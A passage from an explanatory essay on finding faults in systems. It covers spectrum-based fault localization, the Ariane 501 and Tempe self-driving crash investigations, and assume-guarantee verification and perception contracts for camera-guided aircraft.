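| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.00 | 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 | 2 / √12 ≈ 0.58 |

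Ochiai ranks the faulty line first. Tarantula ranks line 5 first, because it gives the top score to any line that runs only in failing tests, even if the line runs in just one of them. Line 5 is correct and looks suspicious only because the shop's one express test happened to involve a heavy parcel. If the shop adds a test for a light express parcel, which passes, line 5 falls to 0.71 under Tarantula and line 3 rises to 0.83.

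A score of 1.00 therefore describes a correlation in one set of tests, not the probability that the line is faulty, and a different set can reverse the ranking. But the method needs only one run of the tests and works on any component whose use a tool can record. Researchers have since applied it to the actions of language-model agents and to single neurons.

### Planted bugs and real ones

Researchers have proposed dozens of techniques for ranking code by how likely it is to be faulty, and have usually compared them on bugs they planted themselves. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) examined whether the techniques that do best on planted bugs are also best at finding programmers' own mistakes. They tested seven techniques on 2,995 planted bugs and 310 real ones from the same open-source Java programs. The real bugs came from Defects4J,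 a collection that pairs each bug with its fix.

They rechecked ten earlier claims that one technique beats another. Seven held up on planted bugs, although most of the differences were negligible. None held up on real bugs, where four were reversed and the other six showed no statistically significant difference.

The table gives the average share of a program's statements that a programmer would have to read, going down the list, to reach a faulty one.

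| Technique | Planted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| Tarantula | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Metallaxis | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| MUSE | 7.8% | 20.6% |

The choice between Ochiai and Tarantula made little difference on real bugs. The two did equally well on 232 of the 310 bugs, while Ochiai did better on 66 and Tarantula on 12. Pearson and colleagues also studied a wider set of 156 techniques and found that the choice of formula, which most earlier papers had focused on, explained at most 2% of the variation not due to the bugs themselves.

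Metallaxis and MUSE instead alter one statement at a time and check whether the test results change, which is a crude form of intervention. This works well on planted bugs. If the planted change turned a plus sign into a minus sign, for example, one of the alterations will turn it back and every failing test will pass. A single such alteration almost never repairs a real bug. Metallaxis still beat Ochiai on 168 of the real bugs and lost on 124, but some very bad results made its average worse. About 10% of real bugs involve statements that the tool cannot alter, and it ranks those statements last.

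Even Ochiai's average of 4% puts the faulty statement 400th on the list in a program of 10,000 statements. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018), which tested a wider range of methods on 357 real bugs, notes that a ranking is useful only if the cause is near the top, for instance among the first five. The 4% also covers only the reading needed to reach any one of the faulty statements, but 76% of real fixes change several statements, according to a count that Pearson and colleagues cite. Across all 395 real bugs in the collection, the best technique required reading 4.0% of the program to reach one faulty statement, 8.8% to reach half of them and 19.1% to reach them all.

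When a program has several bugs, one can push another down the list. If one bug causes most of the failing tests, the line that holds another runs in only a few of them and gets a low score. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (2023) presents a method that repeatedly cuts down the set of tests so that these hidden bugs move up. In an evaluation that included 326 program versions with up to 14 real bugs each, the method reduced wasted reading by 30% to 90% compared with the best ordinary formula. This suggests that ordinary rankings work much less well when a program has more than one bug.

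### Whether a ranking helps the programmer

These scores are based on the assumption that a programmer reads down the list and recognises the bug on reaching it. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso watched people use such a list. They gave graduate students 30 minutes for each of two bugs, one in the game Tetris and one in NanoXML, a library that reads structured text files. Some students had a list of statements ranked by Tarantula, and the others had only ordinary debugging tools.

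In the main experiment, with 24 students, average times were slightly shorter with the list for both bugs, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten strongest students, those with the list fixed the Tetris bug in just under 9 minutes, and those without it in about 14 and a half. The list did not help these students on NanoXML, the harder task.

Parnin and Orso then tested ten more students and changed where the faulty statements ranked in the list for some of them. In Tetris they moved the statement down from 7th to 35th place, and in NanoXML they moved it up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students given the higher NanoXML ranking were slower on average. With ten students, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

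The students' click records help to explain the result. Students jumped around the list looking for statements that fitted their own theory of the bug, rather than reading it in order. Several said it mainly helped by pointing them in the right direction. Four students who had the worsened Tetris list found their way to the bug by clicking on a highly ranked statement in the same function.

Of the ten students whose records show them clicking on the faulty statement, only one stopped using the list at that point. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. A line such as `charge = charge + 5` looks wrong only to someone who knows that the surcharge should be 6 pounds.

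The list may have helped students correct the fault instead of hiding its symptom, a benefit that completion times don't measure. In Tetris, the fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways a square block can be turned. Quite a few students, all working without the list, left the setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the symptom disappeared.

The study covered two bugs and a few dozen students, so it cannot settle whether rankings help in general. But it undermines the assumption behind the usual scores that programmers fix a bug faster when the faulty line is ranked higher. Li, Zhu, Orso and colleagues (2018) later said in *Enlightened Debugging* that the usual assumptions about developers' behaviour are often unrealistic, and proposed an interactive method that uses the developer's feedback. All these studies predate language models that can find and repair bugs, so they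 show what a ranking alone offers, not how quickly a programmer could fix the same bugs today.

### What both methods take for granted

Model-based diagnosis and spectrum-based rankings both start from a fixed list of parts. Reiter notes that his theory cannot handle a bridge fault, in which current crosses between two wires that should be separate. Every component on the list may be working correctly, because the fault is a connection that the circuit diagram doesn't show.

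Missing code causes the same problem in software. Pearson and colleagues report that 30% of real fixes only add code, so the original program has no faulty line to find. They had to work out by hand every place where the missing code could go, and they counted a ranking as successful when it reached any of them. If the shop's program lacked a surcharge for deliveries to islands, the failing tests would point to whichever correct lines ran for those parcels.

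Someone also has to know the correct output. They can work it out by arithmetic for the circuit and from the shop's price list for the program. Spectrum-based methods need at least one failing test, so they can't rank the components if nobody recognises a wrong result. A spoken or written answer from an AI system often has no single correct version to compare it with.

Both methods also treat each component as either right or wrong, and model-based diagnosis requires that this not change during the investigation. De Kleer and Williams exclude components whose behaviour changes over time, such as those that fail intermittently. This would also exclude a language model that gives different answers to the same question.

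Small errors are even harder to handle. De Kleer and Williams mention two earlier programs for diagnosing circuits, SOPHIE and LOCAL, that had to work with imprecise values. When two values differ slightly, it is hard to tell whether they conflict or agree within the precision of the analysis.

Suppose the multipliers in the multiplier circuit are approximate, and the specification allows each an error of up to 1. If X is 5, Y is 5 and Z is 7, the adders correctly output F = 10 and G = 12, the same readings as before. Every component is within its specification, so there is no conflict set and the minimal diagnosis is that nothing is broken. F is still 2 too low, and replacing M1 with a perfect multiplier would raise it only to 11.

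## Two accident investigations: Ariane 501 and the 2018 Tempe crash

A component can meet its specification and still destroy the system around it if the specification doesn't suit that system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501, failed this way on 4 June 1996. It veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the launch sequence because of software that had worked on Ariane 4. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Official investigators had detailed logs in both cases and explained the rocket's failure almost completely, but they did not establish which single correction to the car's software would have saved the pedestrian.

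### From a reused program to an explosion

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

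The heads of the European and French space agencies appointed an independent board to investigate. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), worked back from the explosion to the original error. In the order in which they happened, the events were:

1. Software that aligned each unit before launch kept running after lift-off, as its designers had intended. It would have stopped after about 40 seconds of flight.
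2. The software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value rose much higher than the designers had expected.
3. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, a format that holds nothing above 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large and the conversion caused an error.
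4. The backup unit shut down its processor. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data.
6. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

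The alignment software served no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, it let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

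Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They deliberately left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

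### A unit that followed the wrong specification

The supplier of the units had followed the specification, which required a unit to report any error of this kind, store the details and shut down its processor. The specification did not require the unit to work on Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out.

In terms of contracts, the unit guaranteed correct measurements on the assumption that the horizontal bias would fit into 16 bits. That assumption held for Ariane 4's trajectory but not for Ariane 5's, so the guarantee no longer applied and the unit did not break its contract. A backward search would next look for whoever should have made sure the assumption held. On Ariane 5 nobody had that task, because the specification mentioned neither the limit nor the trajectory.

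The shutdown rule was sensible for random hardware faults, which are unlikely to strike both units at once, but a design error in shared software affects both. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board says that, as a result, "two still healthy critical units of equipment" were switched off. It still attributes the loss to errors in both the specification and the design of the units' software, so it does not excuse the design on the grounds that it met the specification.

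The chain of events also shows what some corrections would have achieved.

| Correction | Probable effect on flight 501 |
|---|---|
| Protect the conversion | No error occurs and both units keep working |
| Stop the alignment software at lift-off | The conversion never runs during the flight |
| Keep the processors running after an error | The units go on sending their best estimates |
| Prevent the error in one unit only | The main computer uses the unit that works |
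| Make the main computer reject diagnostic data | The rocket is still lost, because neither unit is supplying measurements |

Any of the first four corrections would probably have saved the rocket, so each missing correction passes the but-for test. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could recommend more than one, and it called for switching off the alignment software after lift-off, requiring every sensor to keep sending its best available data, and including the trajectory in specifications and tests.

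### Would a written contract have exposed the error?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, argued that the underlying mistake was to reuse software without a precise statement of its conditions of use. They rejected other explanations, including incompetence, bad management, the programming language and poor testing. Their remedy was Design by Contract, a method in which programmers write contracts into the code. Meyer had built the method into Eiffel, a programming language he designed. In this case the contract would have required the horizontal bias to stay below a stated maximum. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, but admitted that such judgements are risky after the event.

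Jézéquel and Meyer gave three reasons, which Garlington (1997) quotes and disputes in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The first was that reviewers would have compared every use of the software with its contract and found the mismatch. The second was that automatic checks might have caught the error during testing. The third was that the checks could also have run during the flight, though they thought limits on computing time would probably have prevented this.

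Garlington first objects that the sample contract checked a conversion from one integer to another. The rocket's error arose earlier, when a floating-point number was converted to an integer, so the check would have come too late. The sample also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same error. A more careful programmer could correct these drafting mistakes, but they show that a contract can itself be faulty. The engineers who thought an overflow impossible might also have seen no reason to write a contract against it.

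Garlington's objection about missing information is harder to answer. A reviewer needed to know Ariane 5's trajectory to see that it would exceed the limit, and the supplier's specification left the trajectory out. A different company was responsible for the complete system. Automatic checks during testing would not have helped either, because nobody tested the units under Ariane 5 flight conditions. Garlington adds that a test of the integrated system would have exposed the error without contracts.

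Jézéquel replied that the original article was "much less ambitious" than Garlington had made it sound. Meyer and Gillon (2000) continued the argument about reuse online, where they disagreed about what the engineers had reused. Gillon thought they had reused the whole inertial unit, not a piece of software. If so, the people who decided to reuse it might never have looked at a contract inside the code.

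The findings of the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board partly support both sides. The board says that the unit's specification should have stated its operating limits, and that this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer wanted, except that the limits would be in a document that the rocket's designers read. But the board also recommends including the trajectory in specifications, which supports Garlington's point that a limit is useful only to someone who can compare it with the expected conditions.

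The two accounts differ on how good the original analysis was. Jézéquel and Meyer say the engineers were right to rule out an overflow on Ariane 4. The board agrees that Ariane 4 could not reach the limit, but found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. If the engineers had been required to write a contract, they might have done that analysis, or they might only have written down what they already believed.

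### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m., a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road from left to right, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's log. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the system's classifications of the woman and its predictions of where she would go. Radar detected her first, and the later classifications came from lidar, a laser sensor.

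| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
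| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal typical of its class. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so after most changes the woman appeared to be standing still. When the class stayed the same long enough to provide some history, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along that lane.

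The system did not assign a goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from someone's speed and direction that they were crossing if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact the system planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds it determined that this was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second in such cases, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the system was to check the hazard again, and the operator could take control. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

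After the delay, the system was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent a collision, not merely soften it. It still could not prevent this one within its limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent most of the previous 6 seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

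The Volvo also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

### Correcting one thing at a time

A correct classification might have been enough, because if the system had identified the woman as a pedestrian from the start, it could have predicted her crossing from her movement. But the NTSB does not report testing this correction, and it gives two different reasons for the misclassification. In one passage, it says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which implies a gap in the design. In another, it says that identifying objects is difficult for any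 automated driving system, which implies that a component made an error on a hard task.

Keeping her earlier positions might also have helped, since several seconds of them would have shown her moving steadily across the road. However, the system also relied on the goals it assigned to vehicles and bicycles, and these pointed along the lane. It is unclear how the system would have combined a longer history with a wrong goal.

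Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. According to the company, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and began braking in time to prevent the crash. This version kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also removed the system's delay before emergency braking. Because the simulation tested a whole software version, it can't show whether any one change would have been enough.

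The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate for the delay. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced its speed at that point to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 metres per second,

or about 17 mph. This assumes that the brakes reached full strength at once. Uber's system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, and with that limit in force the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would have achieved even less, because the system would still have refused to brake hard for a collision it could not prevent.

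A police test found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her, if the brakes had acted instantly. Real brakes take time to respond, so the car might still have hit her even with the delay and both limits removed. But a slower car would also have arrived later, which could have given her time to walk clear. We can't tell from these estimates whether she would have survived.

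The evidence about the factory braking is better. Volvo simulated the standard car with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Of the technical factors, the disabled braking is therefore the most likely to have changed the outcome.

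But simply leaving the factory system on might not have produced the simulated results. Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo rated the pedestrian function for speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. The tests also left out Uber's own system, whose radars were the reason for disabling the Volvo brakes. To make the two systems work together after the crash, Uber had to change its radar frequency, and the companies had to agree which system would have priority in an emergency.

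The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The streetlights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their inattention, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The but-for test alone does not justify ranking the operator's failure above the others, because the evidence suggests that either an attentive operator or the car's factory-installed automatic braking could have prevented the death. The agency's stated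 purpose is to improve safety, and its rules exclude assigning fault or blame.

Uber also had reason to doubt that its operators would always be attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, although it rarely checked the camera footage. About five months before the crash, it reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are poor at monitoring automated systems and are more likely to miss a failure when failures are rare. The system's emergency design depended on someone watching the road, and Uber had no reliable way to ensure that.

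### Accidents between working parts

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies system safety, argues that accidents can arise from interactions among components that each meet their requirements. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, and engineers who check components separately can miss a danger however carefully they work. Ariane 501 is a good example because its inertial units followed their specification. Garlington likewise says the fault lay in using the unit within the larger rocket, not in a contradiction within the unit's design.

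The Tempe crash fits the argument less well, because not every part worked as it should have. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The braking delay, the limits on braking and the deactivation of the Volvo system all worked as their designers intended. But the operator broke her instructions, and the system misclassified a pedestrian.

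A defender of compositional verification can reply that interaction accidents are evidence of missing requirements, not of a limit to decomposition. The assume-guarantee rule applies only if each component's assumptions are shown to hold. On Ariane 5, nobody had shown that the trajectory would keep the horizontal bias within its limit, so the accident is not a counterexample to the rule. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test of the unit, using simulated signals from the predicted flight, would have exposed the failure, so checking this one component under the right conditions would have been enough.

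This reply is convincing for Ariane, but Leveson's practical point still holds. The right conditions depended on the rest of the rocket, so nobody could have found them by examining the unit alone. But once someone had asked what those conditions were, it was easy to write and test the missing requirement that the unit work throughout Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

The reply is weaker for Tempe. Uber could have required its system to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and it later made that change. A requirement to recognise every pedestrian is much harder to state in a form engineers can prove, because nobody has precisely defined all the ways a pedestrian can appear to a sensor. Uber already required its operators to watch the road but lacked a dependable way to ensure that they did.

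### What the investigators could settle

About five weeks after it began work, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the chain of technical events that led to the failure established "beyond reasonable doubt". Searchers had recovered both inertial units from the debris. The active unit was especially useful because it had failed second, and the rocket could transmit certain details only from the first unit to fail. Investigators read the units' memories and checked the program code. They then ran the software on a computer with the actual flight trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

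Investigators of the Tempe crash had an equally detailed record of what the driving system did. Uber supplied the data, and the NTSB confirmed that the data on the car's movement agreed with Volvo's recorders. The data established the order of events to within fractions of a second. They also showed that the system's classifications were wrong, since investigators knew the object was a woman with a bicycle.

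Those classifications were harder to explain than the Ariane failure. On Ariane, investigators could compare the horizontal bias with a fixed limit and say exactly why the conversion failed. The Tempe log recorded the classes the system assigned to the woman, but investigators had no comparable limit to explain why it chose "bicycle" at one moment and "unknown object" at the next.

The two investigations also differed in what their simulations tested. The Ariane simulations reran the original software and reproduced the failure, which confirmed the suspected cause. The Tempe simulations tested replacements, either Volvo's factory system or a later version of Uber's software, and provide evidence that another system could have avoided the crash. To find out which fault in the original software contributed to the crash, investigators would have had to rerun that software with one correction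 at a time.

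## An aircraft steered by a camera and a neural network

Investigators of the Tempe crash knew that the perception system's outputs were wrong, but they had no stated limit to compare them with. One way to get such a limit is to derive it from a requirement on the whole vehicle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways.

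A camera on the plane photographs the taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses each picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle relative to that line. A conventional controller steers according to these two numbers, the plane moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The safety requirements are that the plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it, because a larger angle would make the plane hard to manoeuvre.

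### Two ways to write a contract for the network

A full contract for TaxiNet would have to specify which estimates are acceptable for every possible picture. Each picture is 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody knows how to express "the centre line is 3 metres to the left" as a condition on those numbers, and a developer who could would not need to train a network. The condition would also have to cover the weather and the camera, because the same position produces different pictures in rain, at dusk or through a dirty lens. Developers instead train the network on labelled examples, which give the right answer only for the pictures they include.

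In their 2018 paper, Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed starting from the network and proving whatever they could about it. Their worked example was a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light turns red. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that the car stops in time if the network labels the light "red". The contract for the network is that any picture close enough to a known picture of a red light gets the label "red". Together the contracts imply the requirement, but only for pictures inside the regions where a solver has proved the second one. The paper's most detailed results came from the drone networks, which have five inputs each.

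The 2018 proposal also left open how to relate these regions to the requirement on the whole system. The 2023 method starts from that requirement and works back to the network's outputs. It doesn't require analyzing the network or writing a contract over pictures.

### Deriving the weakest assumption

The method divides the system into two subsystems. The first contains the controller and a model of how the plane moves, both simple enough for model checking. The second contains the camera and the network. The assume-guarantee rule then requires an assumption about the second subsystem that is enough to keep the first one safe, and software can work this out automatically:

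1. Check that the controller keeps the plane safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes any mistakes in the steering itself, and here it found none.
2. Let the estimates take any value, however wrong, and mark every situation in which the plane breaks a requirement.
3. Work backwards. If the plane will reach a marked situation before the next estimate arrives, mark the earlier situation too, because perception can no longer prevent the failure.
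4. Keep the sequences of estimates that cannot lead to a marked situation, and forbid the rest.

The result is called the weakest assumption because it restricts the camera and network no more than necessary. When it refers to both the plane's true positions and the estimates, the modelled system is safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy it.

The simplest version of the taxiing model has three positions and three headings. The plane is within 2.7 metres of the centre line, or further to the left or right, and it points left, right or straight ahead to within about 12 degrees. The network can therefore give nine different estimates, and the controller turns each one into one of three commands.

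| Estimated position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

A turn from a straight heading moves the plane one zone sideways and leaves it pointing that way. A turn in the opposite direction straightens it. If the plane goes straight on while pointing to one side, it moves another zone in that direction. Part of the derived assumption is as follows:

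| True position of the plane | Commands that break a requirement | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | None | All 9 |
| Right, pointing straight | Turn right | 6 of 9 |
| Right, pointing right | Turn right or go straight | 3 of 9 |

In the last row, only a left turn is safe, so the acceptable estimates are the three that produce a left turn. "Right, pointing right" is correct, while "right, pointing straight" and "centre, pointing right" are wrong but harmless. An engineer can use this row as a test by showing the network a labelled picture taken from that position and checking whether its estimate is one of the three.

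This test can give a very different result from ordinary accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues publish the network's error rates on 11,108 labelled pictures and treat its errors in position and heading as independent. We can use those rates to calculate how often its estimates are correct and how often they are acceptable when the plane is near an edge and pointing outwards.

| True position of the plane | Exactly correct | Acceptable |
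|---|---|---|
| Left, pointing left | 31% | 97% |
| Right, pointing right | 31% | 74% |

The network is equally accurate in both positions, but it puts the plane in danger almost nine times as often on the right. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would miss this.

The derived assumptions are small compared with the model of the controller and plane. With three position zones, the model has 99 states and an assumption about the estimates alone has 7. With 101 zones, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The software took about 82 seconds to derive the larger assumption on a laptop.

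Păsăreanu and colleagues did not complete the second half of the proof, which would show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They consider a formal check infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They also left testing and training the network against the assumption to future work, although their industrial partner was using the derived conditions to help write the network's requirements.

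### What a violation shows

Suppose a plane runs off the right side of the taxiway, and investigators later establish its true position at each moment. They can then check whether each estimate was in the acceptable set. If any was not, the camera and network violated the derived assumption. If all were, the fault is in the controller or in the model of the plane's movement. For example, the plane may have turned less sharply than the model predicted because the taxiway was wet.

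This is more than the Tempe investigators could do, but it doesn't identify the faulty part within the perception subsystem. The derived assumption places no conditions on the picture, so the camera and network must satisfy it in any surroundings. A defect in the network's training would violate it, and so would mud on the lens or glare from a low sun that hides the centre line. With such glare, perhaps no network could have given an acceptable estimate. An investigator can distinguish a bad network from a picture it was never meant to handle only if somebody has specified the network's intended conditions.

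Which of the network's errors cause a violation also depends on the controller. Suppose the plane is on the right and pointing right, but the network estimates "right, pointing left". The controller goes straight and the plane leaves the taxiway. A controller that turned left whenever the estimate put the plane on the right would keep the plane on the taxiway despite this error. But if the network gave the same estimate when the plane was in the centre and pointing left, that controller would fail because it would turn the plane too far. The original controller would go straight and keep the plane within the limits.

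### Monitoring without the true position

The plane's true position isn't available to the system while the plane is moving, so the network estimates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that other sensors might sometimes supply the true position. For other cases, they derive a second assumption that refers only to the network's sequence of estimates. A monitor can check the estimates against this assumption and stop the plane at the first violation.

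The monitor does not have the plane's true position, so it has to calculate where the plane should be. In the model, the plane starts in the centre, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one effect, so the estimates received so far determine its position. This is a form of dead reckoning, in which a navigator calculates a position from the starting point and the movements since. The 7 states of the smallest assumption correspond to the 7 combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach, and the 301 states of the largest follow the same pattern.

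The monitor is therefore only as reliable as its model of the plane's movement. Suppose the first two estimates are "centre, pointing left" and "centre, pointing straight". According to the model, the first was wrong, because the plane started out straight. The controller's right turn would then have taken the plane into the right-hand zone, where acting on the second estimate would send it off the taxiway, so the monitor stops it. But if a gust of wind had turned the plane left before the first picture, both estimates could be correct and the plane could be back on course. The monitor would then have stopped a safe plane, and an investigator who trusted it would blame the network.

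When Păsăreanu and colleagues added the monitor to a probabilistic model of the system, a model checker confirmed that neither safety requirement could be broken. They also calculated the probability that the monitor would intervene during a run. It approached 1 as the run got longer, but more slowly when the network was more accurate.

The published error rates suggest that the monitor could intervene early. The network misclassifies a straight heading as a left heading in 30% of pictures, which usually makes the controller turn right. The plane is then on the right and pointing right, where 26% of estimates are unacceptable. Allowing for the other possible paths, the monitor would stop the plane at the second picture in about 8% of runs. This figure doesn't predict how often the real aircraft would stop, because the model is coarse and a single turn moves the plane a whole zone. But it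 shows that a monitor can guarantee safety and still be too restrictive to use.

### From certainty to probabilities

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies the same system and calculates how likely the plane is to break a requirement. It replaces the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. The probabilities come from the same number of labelled pictures. With five position zones, the network chose the right zone for 62% of pictures and the right heading for 70%.

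The researchers also added a check that looks for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. If a picture fails, the system takes another, and it stops the plane after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed. Among those, accuracy rose to 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated probability of breaking a requirement fell.

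The researchers report a very small probability that the system would have to stop the plane, but their model gives every new picture the same 82% chance of passing, whether or not the previous one passed. Their code sets a limit of ten failures, and the chance of failing every time is 0.179 to the power of 10, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, glare or mud that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so long runs of failures should be much more common.

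The analysis also assumes that the labelled pictures are representative and that conditions do not change over time. An investigator can use its probabilities only to rank the suspected components, as with the test results in the simplified self-driving car.

### Contracts that include the conditions

A perception contract adds the missing conditions. It assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

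- **Conformance:** within a stated range of environments, the perception system's estimate always falls in the permitted set.
- **Correctness:** the whole system meets its requirement as long as every estimate falls in the permitted set.

The weakest assumption depends only on the requirement and the rest of the system, so it would be the same for any network. A perception contract also has to fit the errors the actual network makes.

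*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds such contracts for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft's perception system finds known points on the runway in each picture and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The researchers varied the ambient light and the sun's angle. Their software measures the estimation errors, fits a contract to them, and calculates every path the aircraft could take if its estimates stay within the contract. If some of these paths leave the approach corridor, the software divides up the starting positions, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and tries again.

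The contract is statistical, because nobody can test every picture. The researchers wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform. To be 99.9% confident that the measured share was at most one percentage point too high, they needed

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples,

and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds, the software had a contract to which 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed, together with the lighting conditions in which it applied.

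Those conditions were not obvious in advance. The perception system generally did badly in dim light, but the right sun position could compensate. It also did badly in some conditions with almost normal brightness, because glare made the runway too bright for it to find the points.

The aircraft stayed in the corridor in all 30 simulated landings within the approved conditions, but left it in 8 of 10 landings outside them. An investigator who knew the brightness and the angle of the sun could tell whether a failure was inside or outside the approved conditions. But the published contract covers only these two factors, so a dirty lens on a bright day would still look like a fault in the network.

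The safety proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but more than 7% of the samples did not. All 30 landings were safe, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. During those landings, about 1.4% of estimates fell outside the contract without causing a failure. Li and colleagues add that their guarantees assume the pictures taken in use come from the same distribution as the samples.

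### Using the contract while driving

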